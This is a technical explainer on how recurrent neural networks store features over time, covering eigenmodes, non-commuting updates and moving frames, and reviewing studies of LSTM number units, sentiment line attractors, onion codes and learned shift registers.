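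The eigenmode reply works better for a researcher than for the network. A researcher has the input sequence and can count the steps since "dogs", but the output layer receives only the current state, which doesn't record when anything arrived. Knowing the turn also doesn't help once two items have cancelled. In the quarter-turn network, the state after "cats and dogs" is (0, 0), so no reader can recover a plural from it, even one that knows $V$ exactly.

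### Where the modes stop helping

The eigenvectors of a general matrix need not be at right angles, and when two of them nearly coincide, the split into modes becomes delicate. Consider

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so both modes fade, and its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), are less than 6 degrees apart. A feature written along the second axis is the difference of two much larger pieces, since $(0, 1) = 10\,(1, 0) - 10\,(1, -0.1)$. The pieces cancel in unit 1 at first, but they fade at different rates. Unit 1 therefore rises from 0 to 1, 1.7 and 2.2 over the first three steps and peaks at about 2.7 after six, even though both modes are shrinking. Measuring the second mode is also sensitive to noise, because it requires multiplying unit 2 by −10, which amplifies any noise in that unit tenfold.

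*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) gives a general bound on the growth of stored content. Over any stretch of time, this growth is at most that of the fastest mode times a constant, $\|S\|\,\|S^{-1}\|$. The constant is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In the example it is about 20, so the bound is loose, but it shows how much extra growth the eigenvalues alone do not rule out.

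Some matrices can't be split into separate modes. The shear from the previous section is one of these, called defective, because all its eigenvectors lie on one line. A reader who knows the lag $k$ can still undo the shear by subtracting $k$ times unit 2 from unit 1, but can't treat number and tense as separate modes. A small change to the matrix can remove the defect. For example, changing the shear's lower right entry from 1 to 0.99 gives it a second eigenvector, about half a degree from the first. In practice, a defective matrix is an extreme case of nearly parallel modes. A matrix with an eigenvalue of zero is worse, because it erases the content along that mode, which then can't be recovered.

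The nonlinearity is a more basic reason not to treat the whole change as a matter of coordinates. In a linear network, you can describe the state along any axes and rewrite the matrices to match, and the network stays the same. You can't do this when $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. For example, tanh maps the vector (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), which has length 1.08. If you first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (0, 1.41), and tanh maps it to (0, 0.89), which has length 0.89.

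Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates before each nonlinearity can be replaced by a linear map after it. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix qualifies. For the logistic function, only reorderings of the units qualify. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also allows rescaling each unit by a positive factor. Tanh allows sign flips as well as reorderings, because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. A change from units to eigenmodes almost never qualifies for any of these three nonlinearities.

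Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the choice of axes matters in trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues took a small ReLU network with about 87% accuracy, transformed the features at one layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. They also counted how many units in a larger network matched recognisable concepts. Rotating the axes lowered the count when a ReLU followed the layer, but not in a version without one. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports more generally that activations may cluster along the axes an elementwise function singles out. The networks in these experiments have no recurrence, but the same mathematics applies to a recurrent tanh. It gives the original units a special status, so content that leaves a unit has moved in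 a way that relabelling cannot undo.

### When each input brings its own matrix

So far $V$ has been the same at every step. Gates, and the changing slopes of $\sigma$, make the effective matrix depend on the input. The cleanest setting for studying this is a state-space model, a modern recurrent layer whose update is linear in the old state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here both $A_t$ and $b_t$ may depend on the input. The question is whether one set of modes can work for every matrix $A_t$ the inputs might produce.

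Rochau gives the exact condition, which is a classical result of linear algebra applied to the whole family of updates. One fixed basis makes every update diagonal if and only if each update is diagonalisable and every two of them commute, meaning that $AB = BA$. Half of this is easy, since diagonal matrices always commute. For the other half, suppose $A$ and $B$ commute and $Av = \lambda v$. Then $A(Bv) = B(Av) = \lambda (Bv)$, so $Bv$ is also an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $A$ has only one line of such vectors, $Bv$ must lie on it, which makes $v$ an eigenvector of $B$ too. (Repeated eigenvalues need a little more work.)

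When the condition holds, a feature is still easy to follow. Suppose every word turns the same plane, "near" by 30 degrees, "the" by 10 and "tree" by 50. After "near the tree", the feature has turned by 90 degrees, whatever the order of the words. Finding it now requires a running sum of the angles, because the lag alone is no longer enough. Rochau also shows that one can remove the turn from the state altogether. The network turns each item backwards by the running total when it writes, and turns the read direction backwards by the running total when it reads, so the state only scales. Of two recent models, Mamba-3 uses this trick, whereas DeltaNet has updates that generally don't commute.

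Turns about different axes don't commute either. Let word A turn a three-dimensional state 90 degrees about the first axis, which sends axis 2 to axis 3 and axis 3 to minus axis 2. Let word B turn it 90 degrees about the third axis, which sends axis 1 to axis 2 and axis 2 to minus axis 1. The network has stored "plural" along the first axis.

| Words read | After the first word | After the second word |
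|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B, then A | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The same two words leave the feature on axis 2 or axis 3 depending on their order. Each turn has its own modes, but no line stays in place under both, because A keeps only the first axis in place and B moves it. A longer text can put the feature on any of the three axes with either sign. With most angles other than 90 degrees, the feature can end up in infinitely many directions. Small adjustments to the matrices can't fix this, because two updates that don't commute still don't commute after any sufficiently small change.

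### Coordinates that turn with the state

There is one more way to hold the feature still. Instead of looking for fixed axes that suit every update, let the axes move. A moving frame is a set of coordinates that turns along with the state, and the natural choice is the product of all updates so far, $\Pi_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_1$. Write the state in these coordinates as $\tilde h_t = \Pi_t^{-1} h_t$. If every update is invertible, substituting into the recurrence gives

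$$\tilde h_t = \tilde h_{t-1} + \Pi_t^{-1} b_t$$

The matrix that multiplies the old state is now the identity, so nothing stored turns, fades or mixes. The outputs are exactly those of the original network, so one can't tell from a network's inputs and outputs whether its features turn. If "real" means independent of every choice of coordinates, the change isn't real, even when the updates don't commute.

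But Rochau also accounts for the turning, which has moved into how the network reads and writes. The network now has to write through $\Pi_t^{-1}$ and read through $\Pi_t$, and both may depend on the entire past input. Similarly, a moving car stays in the middle of a map that slides along with it, but you must know where the map is to find the car.

In the moving frame, each individual memory has a fixed direction, but "plural" as a kind of fact does not, because its direction depends on what the network read before the noun. The two words A and B show this. The old plural stays at (1, 0, 0) whatever comes next. If a second plural noun arrives after both words, and the original network again writes it along the first axis, the moving frame stores it along (0, 0, 1) when the order was A, B and along (0, −1, 0) when the order was B, A. A probe trained on many sentences would therefore have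 much the same problem as before.

Storing the frame also takes extra memory. When all updates share the same planes, the frame consists of one angle per plane, or 325 numbers for a state of 650 units. Without shared planes, it can require a full matrix of 422,500 numbers. Fading also makes the arithmetic unstable. If every update shrinks the state by a tenth, then after 100 steps the network has to multiply each new item by about 38,000 before writing it. The construction fails if a forget gate is exactly zero, because multiplication by zero has no inverse.

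### How much a reader has to know

The table orders the cases by what a reader needs to find a stored feature's direction, besides the current state and the network's weights.

| How the updates act on the feature | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| They only scale it, by positive amounts | Nothing more |
| The same matrix turns it at every step | The lag |
| Each input turns it, and the turns commute | The total turn since writing |
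| Each input turns it, and the turns don't commute | Every input since writing, in order |
| A nonlinearity also bends it | The states along the way, in effect a rerun of the network |

A single read direction is sure to work at every lag only in the first case. (A feature that turns may still have a part that doesn't, as with (1, 0, 1) above.) *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks* is right on this point, and it matters for the network itself, because the output layer can read only along fixed directions. Calling the features "uninterpretable" is a much stronger claim. It is wrong for a fixed linear recurrence, where the lag is enough to find the feature, and for commuting turns, where a running sum is enough. It is closest to the truth for updates that are strongly nonlinear or don't commute, but even then a researcher who has the weights and the text can compute where the feature went.

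## Do trained networks change how they encode the same fact over time?

A recurrent matrix can rotate a stored feature, but training may produce a matrix that doesn't rotate the important ones. The best-known measurements on language date from 2018 to 2020, when LSTMs were still common language models. Several were made on the same network, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia.

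### One probe for each time step

Giulianelli and colleagues tested the probe from each time step on every other step and arranged the accuracies in a grid called a temporal generalisation matrix, a tool they borrowed from neuroscience.

Rotation would produce a recognisable pattern in such a matrix. Suppose the quarter-turn network stores "singular" or "plural", each equally often, along its first axis and receives no further input. A probe fitted at lag 0 reads unit 1. Its accuracy is 100% at lag 0, 50% at lag 1, when unit 1 is zero, and 0% at lag 2, when the sign of unit 1 has flipped.

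| Probe fitted at | Tested at lag 0 | Tested at lag 1 | Tested at lag 2 | Tested at lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Lag 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Lag 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Lag 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy depends only on the number of steps between fitting and testing, so each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place.

The LSTM's matrix had a different shape. The test sentences had the subject at position 0, a noun of the opposite number (an "attractor") at position 3, and the verb at position 6. The probes read the second layer's memory cell. In sentences where the network preferred the correct verb, probes trained at positions 1 to 5 worked well on states from the other positions in that range, even across the attractor, and the probe from position 4 transferred best. Probes trained at the subject and the verb transferred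 poorly. If the feature turned by the same angle at every step, it couldn't become unreadable between positions 0 and 1 and then stay readable from 1 to 5. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has a short-term "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code for the words that follow.

An earlier experiment in the same paper fitted one probe to the states from all positions together, to test whether a single direction could work throughout a sentence. On the second layer's memory cell, this probe averaged 91% across time steps for sentences the network got right and 65% for those it got wrong. One fixed direction thus recovers number fairly well throughout a sentence, at least when the network succeeds. In the sentences the network got wrong, the separate probes already did worse at the first two positions, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor,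 they fell below chance, which suggests that they were detecting the attractor's number instead of the subject's.

Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information the probes read. They paused the network just after the subject, applied probes to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers, and shifted those states slightly in the direction that reduced the probes' error. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences (a gain of only three sentences out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar (18 out of 369). The probes' directions therefore affect the network's predictions. The correction persisted as the network read on and also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

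### Two units for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched the same network for units that encode grammatical number. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy only on sentences with singular subjects, and removing unit 776 lowered it only on those with plural subjects.

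| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than ten points, and a network that guesses would score 50%.

When a singular subject arrives, the write gate $i_t$ of unit 988 opens and the cell takes a strongly negative value. The write gate closes about one word later, and the forget gate $f_t$ stays near 1. With $i_t = 0$ and $f_t = 1$, the cell update reduces to $c_t = c_{t-1}$, so the cell keeps its value while the network reads "near the cars". Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, so the stored value raises the score of one form and lowers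 that of the other. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Each unit is a feature with a fixed read direction, in this case a single axis.

Another unit, 1150, appears to control the timing. It stays active from the subject to the verb, and it has exceptionally positive weights into the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative weights into their write gates. In this circuit, the recurrent matrices carry a signal about when to store the number, while the stored number stays in place.

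The rest of the network encodes the number of the latest noun, always along much the same direction, and each new noun overwrites the last. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's states at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988, and tested it on the states at later words. They scored it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of singular and plural, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", the score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about 0 at "cars", because the direction now encoded the number of "cars" instead of the number of "boy".

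This offers another explanation for the poor transfer from the subject in Giulianelli and colleagues' matrix. At the subject, the latest noun and the subject are the same word, so a probe trained there can rely on the short-lived units as well as the lasting ones. Once an attractor appears, the latest noun differs in number from the subject, and the probe fails even though neither kind of unit has changed its code. Similarly, a probe trained at the verb can read number from the verb itself. This doesn't fully explain the poor transfer, because the probe trained at the subject also did poorly at positions before the attractor. But it does show that poor transfer alone can't establish that a feature's encoding has changed.

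Most of the network's units don't hold old content for long. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, gave the same LSTM 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each once with its real first half and 30 times with a random replacement. They then measured how many words of the shared second half it took for the resulting difference in each unit's activity to halve. About 70% of the 635 second-layer units they could measure took less than 3 words, and only about 13% took more than 7. The number units took about 3 words and unit 1150 about 7. Many more units would have kept differing if old content were circulating through the whole layer, so only a minority of units in this network have much old content to rotate.

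Similar number units appear in other training runs. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 LSTMs trained on Italian and found the same pattern of gates and stable cell values in 19 of them. In seven of these, a single unit stored both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Across the 20 networks, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Separate units of the same kind stored grammatical gender.

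With so few units, the networks can carry only one grammatical number across a long gap. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network must store the number of "farmer" while holding that of "boy". On such sentences, the Italian LSTM did worse than chance at the inner verb, "watches", whereas human readers did better than chance.

Stable features are more likely in an LSTM than in a vanilla network, because an LSTM can keep content in one cell coordinate without passing it through a matrix. A vanilla network has no such route, so a unit can hold its value only if training shapes the weights in $V$ to preserve it. Number units are therefore good evidence about LSTMs but weak evidence about vanilla networks, which Balduzzi and Ghifary criticised most.

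### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on sentiment classification, namely LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla RNNs and a simpler gated design called the update gate RNN. They trained each type on three sets of reviews, from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each network, a numerical search found about 500 states that barely change when no input arrives. In the Yelp LSTM, these states lay along a slightly curved line that ran in the direction of the output weights. When started from a random state and given no input, this network settled near the line within a few steps.

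Such a line of resting points is a line attractor. The state's position on it is a running total of positive and negative words, and a neutral word leaves it roughly where it was. The linear approximation explains why the age of a word hardly matters. Write $J$ for the Jacobian and $u$ for a word's immediate effect. If only the slowest mode matters, the effect after $k$ steps is

$$J^k u \approx \lambda_1^k \, r_1 \,(\ell_1 \cdot u)$$

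where $\ell_1$ picks out the part of the word's effect that lasts, and $r_1$ is the direction in which the network stores it. The eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is close to 1, so the stored effect neither turns nor changes sign. With a time constant of 1,000 steps, about 84% of a word's effect is left after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. In a mode with a time constant of 100, only 17% would be left. The direction $r_1$ also pointed along the line at nearly all the resting points, so a word moved the state in much the same way wherever it stood.

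This stable feature doesn't depend on an element-wise route, since vanilla networks have it too. The evidence from vanilla networks is less clear, though, because the one trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation and, according to the paper, this design can also reach another solution. On all three datasets, the vanilla networks were also slightly less accurate than a simple count of words (92.96% against 93.37% on Yelp, for example). The linear approximation of the LSTM was off by about 10% per step, but the errors built up, and a network that ran entirely on the approximation classified reviews much worse than the original LSTM.

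Tasks with more than two categories give similar results. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and update gate networks to sort texts by topic. With three topics, the states filled a flat triangle with one corner per topic. Two dimensions are enough because only the relative evidence matters. In an artificial version of the task, a word that was evidence for a topic moved the state in the direction of that topic's output weights, wherever the word appeared in the text. The study did not include vanilla networks.

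Both studies used tasks that favour fixed directions. Reviews vary in length, and praise can come in the second sentence or the last without changing whether the review is positive. The output layer reads the total with a single set of weights, so "amazing" has to count in the same way however many words follow it. These results show that training can find a fixed direction when the task requires one.

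### Tokens stored by size

Some codes neither keep their own fixed direction nor rotate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The smallest GRUs got 95% of sequences fully correct, and those with 128 or more units got 100%. They asked how the last state before the repetition stores each token's position.

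The most obvious solution is to give each position its own group of directions. To look for such groups, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions. They then replaced the coordinates for one position, for example position 3, with those from another sequence. If the assignment was right, the network should repeat the original sequence with only its third token changed. They also tested whether the network instead has a group of directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The first two columns of results show how often these edits worked.

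| Units in the GRU | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Same directions, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column tests a different idea, which came from inspecting the gates. In the largest GRU, groups of units shut sharply at different positions, which froze each token in its own part of the state. In a small GRU, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each later token entered the state at a smaller magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call the small GRU's encoding an onion representation.

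As a simplified example, suppose each symbol has its own direction, and the network writes the first token at size 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. After "b a b", the state is 1.01 along the direction for b and 0.1 along the direction for a. The output layer picks the largest component, b. The network receives that b as its next input and subtracts 1 from the b component, which leaves a as the largest at 0.1. After the network repeats a and subtracts 0.1 from the a component, only the 0.01 of b remains.

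The direction for b stays fixed in this example, but a large value along it means b is the first token, and a tiny value means b is the third. No direction stands for "the third token is b". Ordinary linear probes, and probes with a hidden layer, failed to decode the sequence from the 64-unit GRUs, while a probe designed to peel off the layers recovered nearly all of it. The onion code probably saves space. It needs only 30 directions, whereas nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, far more than 64 units can keep at right angles. The code gives access to tokens only in sequence, which suits this task because they come out in the order they went in. Csordás and colleagues don't know whether networks use it on realistic tasks.

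The distances between stored values can change as well. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes networks that received two points on a circle, waited, and then reproduced both in order. The networks stored the pair on a torus (the surface of a ring), with one circular direction for each point, and the geometry of this surface changed over time. Rotation preserves distances, so a moving frame that only rotates couldn't keep such a code fixed.

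### Comparisons with vanilla networks

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, compared vanilla networks with LSTMs and GRUs, all with 12 recurrent units. In one task, a network received three bits and had to output them after a delay. In the other, it was shown a moving block and had to output the block's size, direction and brightness after a delay. The inputs were all zero during the delay. The researchers trained 20 networks of each design for every delay from 1 to 5 steps, and 20 more with a delay that varied randomly over that range. They kept only networks that were at least 98% accurate.

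They then looked for "information relays", the units through which a fact travels from input to output. For a group of units $Y_R$, with $Y_0$ standing for all the others, they calculated

$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

The method measures the information that the input, the output and a group of units share and that the other units lack. It starts with all 12 units in the group and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces this information least, which ranks the units by importance. Setting the top-ranked units for one fact to zero damaged the network's answers about that fact more than its answers about the others, so the ranking identifies units that matter for that fact. Repeating the calculation at each step shows whether the fact stays in the same units.

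In the LSTMs and GRUs, each fact spread for about three steps and then stayed in the same units, while in the vanilla networks it moved from unit to unit at every step. The difference was clearest with the three bits. In the block task, the patterns of relays at different steps had an average correlation above roughly 0.85 for every design, so even the vanilla networks were fairly stable.

Facts moved in vanilla networks trained with a fixed delay. When the delay varied from 1 to 5 steps, vanilla networks kept facts in place almost as well as gated ones. This is probably because, with a fixed delay, the fact has to be readable at only one step, and its location before then doesn't affect the training error. With a varying delay, the same output weights have to work at five different lags. Vanilla networks apply the same matrix at every step, and these answered at least 98% of cases correctly,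 so the facts must have reached a readable place on time. This counts against Hintze and colleagues' suggestion that information diffuses randomly in vanilla networks and that this helps explain their poor long-term memory.

Relays are also an imperfect test of whether a feature keeps the same direction, because they concern single units and ignore signs. They can miss a change. In the quarter-turn network, unit 1 holds one full bit about number at lag 0 and again at lag 2, although its sign has reversed. A relay can also appear when a fixed direction carries the fact. If a matrix swaps units 1 and 2 at every step, a fact written in unit 1 moves back and forth between them, but the sum of the two units stays the same. A probe fitted at lag 0 and tested at lag 2 would catch the reversed sign, and a single probe fitted to the states from all lags together would find the sum. The study used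 only 12 units and two simple tasks, so it provides little evidence about larger vanilla networks.

Theoretical work also suggests that training conditions matter. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) analyses recurrent networks whose training signal comes only at the last step. If the signal is strong, their states shift from a "temporally incoherent" to a "temporally coherent" regime, in which the network represents an input similarly at different time steps. Deep networks with a separate matrix for each layer don't make this shift. Reusing one matrix therefore seems to make coherence possible here, although Balduzzi and Ghifary blamed it for incoherence. This result seems at odds with the vanilla networks of Hintze and colleagues, which also had to answer at one set time but still changed where they stored facts. The strength of the training signal may account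 for the difference. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) also reports that the memory mechanism that emerged in a delayed-response task depended on the length of the delay and the learning rate.

Some tasks depend on how old a fact is. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained vanilla networks with 512 units, and GRUs and LSTMs with 256, to compare each picture in a series with the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. Each task compared the objects' location, category or exact identity, for nine tasks in all. Every network reached more than 90% accuracy on objects seen from new angles.

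Lei and colleagues considered three ways a network could keep the pictures apart. It could keep each picture in one slot until needed. It could have one set of directions for pictures from one step ago, another for those from two steps ago, and so on, and move every picture to the next set at each step. Or it could move pictures in the same way but use separate directions for each kind of object. The evidence favoured the second option. The change that turned a newly seen picture into a memory was the same for different objects, but the changes that preserved the memory afterwards differed from step to step. The networks sorted pictures by age, so a picture's direction changed as new ones came in. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the same kind of age-dependent code among the findings for linear recurrent networks trained to repeat their input after a delay.

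The designs also differed in whether they encoded the same property the same way across tasks. In the vanilla networks, a probe fitted to decode an object's category during one task usually worked during the others. It usually failed in the GRUs and LSTMs, because they used different directions for the same property in different tasks. Gates can therefore keep a feature's encoding stable over time without making it the same across tasks.

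## Why would a network move its features, and can a reader follow them?

The networks of Lei and colleagues sorted pictures by age because their task asked about the picture from one, two or three steps ago. Moving stored content is a simple way to record age. A recurrent network writes every input through the same matrix $W$, so two identical items enter the state along the same direction, wherever they stand in a list. If stored content stays put, the two add up, and the state shows that the item came twice but not when. If the network moves everything it has stored by one place per step, the place of an item shows how long ago it came. (Fading can also mark age, as in the onion code, but old items then become very small.)

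### A three-item shift register

Take a state with three units, or slots, and the recurrent matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At each step this matrix copies slot 3 into slot 2, slot 2 into slot 1, and slot 1 back into slot 3. Engineers call such a circuit a shift register. New items enter at slot 3, and the output layer reads slot 3. The network receives the numbers $p$, $q$ and $r$, then has to repeat the list without further input.

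| Step | Input | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| 2 | $q$ | 0 | $p$ | $q$ |
| 3 | $r$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ |
| 4 | none | $q$ | $r$ | $p$ |
| 5 | none | $r$ | $p$ | $q$ |
| 6 | none | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ |

From step 4 on, the output is $p$, $q$, $r$, and the cycle then starts again.

Whether these features change meaning depends on how we label them. While the list is coming in, slot 3 always holds the current item, slot 2 the one before it and slot 1 the one before that. The slots have fixed meanings if we label them by age. If we label by item ("the first number in the list"), the feature changes direction at every step, which is what Balduzzi and Ghifary object to. Repeating a list requires each item's age, but choosing between "bark" and "barks" requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural, however long ago it appeared, so movement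 only gets in the way.

Three applications of $V$ bring everything back to where it started, so $V^3 = I$ and every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^3 = 1$. The three solutions are

$$\lambda = 1, \qquad \lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2} \pm \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\, i$$

The complex pair of eigenvalues has magnitude 1 and angles of plus and minus 120 degrees, so the shift rotates three-dimensional space by 120 degrees about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1). The component along that line doesn't change, so a fixed read direction along it works at every lag, but it recovers only the sum $p + q + r$. The lists (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) have the same sum, so the information about order is entirely in the component perpendicular to the line, which rotates.

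A linear network with fixed output weights needs these eigenvalues to repeat arbitrary lists of three numbers. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes to the output in proportion to $\lambda^t$, which repeats every three steps only if $\lambda^3 = 1$. This equation has three solutions, and the network needs all of them because each supplies one of the three degrees of freedom in an arbitrary list. Any such network must therefore rotate some of its content, whichever axes we use to describe it.

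### Do networks learn such a circuit?

*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* looks for shift registers in trained vanilla networks with a tanh. Each network received eight vectors, one per step, and each vector consisted of eight numbers that were either 1 or −1. After that it received only zeros and had to continue the sequence by a rule

$$u_t = f(u_{t-1}, u_{t-2}, \dots, u_{t-8})$$

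In the copying task, $f$ returned the vector from eight steps earlier, so the network had to keep repeating the list. In three composition tasks, $f$ was another linear function that combined numbers from several earlier vectors.

The predicted circuit has eight slots, which the paper calls variable memories, each made of eight directions. At every step, each of slots 1 to 7 takes the content of the next slot, and slot 8 receives $f$ applied to the contents of all eight slots. For copying, $f$ returns the content of slot 1, so the circuit is a larger version of the three-slot register. Its eigenvalues lie at multiples of 45 degrees, with eight at each angle.

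A learned matrix looks nothing like a simple shift, because the slots can lie along any directions in the state. But eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of axes, so the researchers compared those. They compared only the angles because the tanh in their networks stops a mode from growing without limit, so an eigenvalue with a magnitude above 1 can still sustain a steady cycle. The table gives the average error in the angles, in radians, over 20 random starts, with test accuracy in brackets. The penalty is a training term that pushes weights towards zero.

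| Task | 64 units, no penalty | 64 units, penalty 0.001 | 128 units, no penalty | 128 units, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | No match (97%) | No match (88%) | 0.0005 (100%) | No match (93%) |
| Composition 1 | 0.0075 (100%) | No match (85%) | 0.0055 (98%) | 0.0031 (98%) |
| Composition 2 | 0.0026 (100%) | 0.0010 (97%) | 0.0031 (98%) | 0.0005 (100%) |
| Composition 3 | 0.0112 (94%) | 0.0011 (100%) | 0.0022 (100%) | 0.0006 (100%) |

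The largest error is about 0.6 degrees. "No match" means the learned matrix had a different rank from the predicted one, so the error is undefined. The rank is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication. Three of the four cases with no match were in networks that hadn't learned the task well. With a penalty of 0.1, every network stayed at 50%, the level of guessing.

The fourth failure was copying with 64 units and no penalty. The circuit for this task requires exactly 64 dimensions, which is all the network had, yet the network learned to use fewer and still got 97% right.

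This match is weaker evidence for the circuit than it appears because, as with the list of three, any linear network that follows the rule exactly must have the corresponding eigenvalues. The match mainly shows that these tanh networks solved the task in a nearly linear way, which they might not have done. Confirming that the slots exist requires locating them in the networks.

### Finding the slots

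The paper's algorithm does this from the weights, with little need for data. In outline, with the three-slot register as the example:

1. Linearise the network around a fixed point, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did. For a tanh network without an offset $b$, that point can be the origin, where every slope is 1 and the Jacobian is just $V$.
2. Start from the output weights. The output layer reads the last slot, so the pseudo-inverse of its weights (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square) gives the directions $\Psi_s$ in which that slot's content lies. In the example, this is the third axis.
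3. Multiply by the recurrent matrix to find the other slots, $\Psi_k = V^{s-k}\, \Psi_s$, where $s$ is the number of items. One multiplication sends the third axis to the second, and another sends it to the first.
4. From each direction, remove any part along modes whose eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1. Content in these modes dies out, so it can't belong to a lasting memory.
5. Put all the directions side by side in a matrix $\Psi$ and compute the new coordinates of the state, $\Psi^{+} h$, where $\Psi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. The slots need not be at right angles, and the pseudo-inverse allows for this by choosing read directions that cancel the interference between them. A standard method for finding the main directions of variation (principal component analysis) then describes whatever activity is left over.

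In one demonstration, a copying network received a list of 16 five-bit vectors that together formed the digits "3141". Plotted unit by unit, the hidden state had no visible pattern. In the new coordinates, the digits were visible and shifted by one slot per step. The recurrent matrix was also readable in these coordinates. A band of entries copied each slot into the next, and a block for the last slot encoded $f$.

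The new coordinates don't hold the items still. They turn a seemingly random path into a regular one, and the reader still has to know the time. In a copying network, $t$ steps after the end of the list, item number $j$ is in slot

$$\big((j - t - 1) \bmod s\big) + 1$$

Two steps after a list of three numbers ends, this gives slot 1 for the third number, and that matches the table for the small register. Separate probes for each time step could also find the items, but they need labelled examples for every step and don't show how the network gets from one step to the next.

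### Where the reading breaks down

The method assumes that the rule $f$ is linear, that the state starts from zero, that the network stays in a region where its linear approximation holds, and that it has enough dimensions for every slot. The last assumption failed in another copying network. Slots for 16 vectors of five bits required 80 dimensions, but only 63 of the learned modes had eigenvalues near or above magnitude 1. The eigenvalues still formed 16 evenly spaced clusters, with three or four in each instead of five. The network had apparently used a nonlinear code to fit 80 bits into 63 dimensions, and projecting its state onto the slots did not give a readable result.

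*Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) extended the tests to networks with an offset and analysed another source of error. The recurrent matrix computes $f$ from the first step, when most slots are still empty. Suppose a three-slot network must output the sum of the last three numbers. After $p$ arrives, the state is $(0, 0, p)$. At the next step, the matrix moves $p$ into slot 2 and puts the sum so far, which is also $p$, into slot 3. The network then adds $q$ to slot 3, which now holds $p + q$, although the method requires it to hold only $q$. The copying task doesn't have this problem, because slot 1 stays empty until the list is complete.

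Even when all the eigenvalues match, small errors in the pseudo-inverse can make the slots unreadable. Nearly parallel eigenvectors cause much the same problem. The linear model also predicts where an item is better than how large it is. With eigenvalues above 1, it predicts endless growth, which the tanh prevents, and the researchers had to rescale each slot before plotting it. In one composition task, short-lived activity hid the slots for the first three steps.

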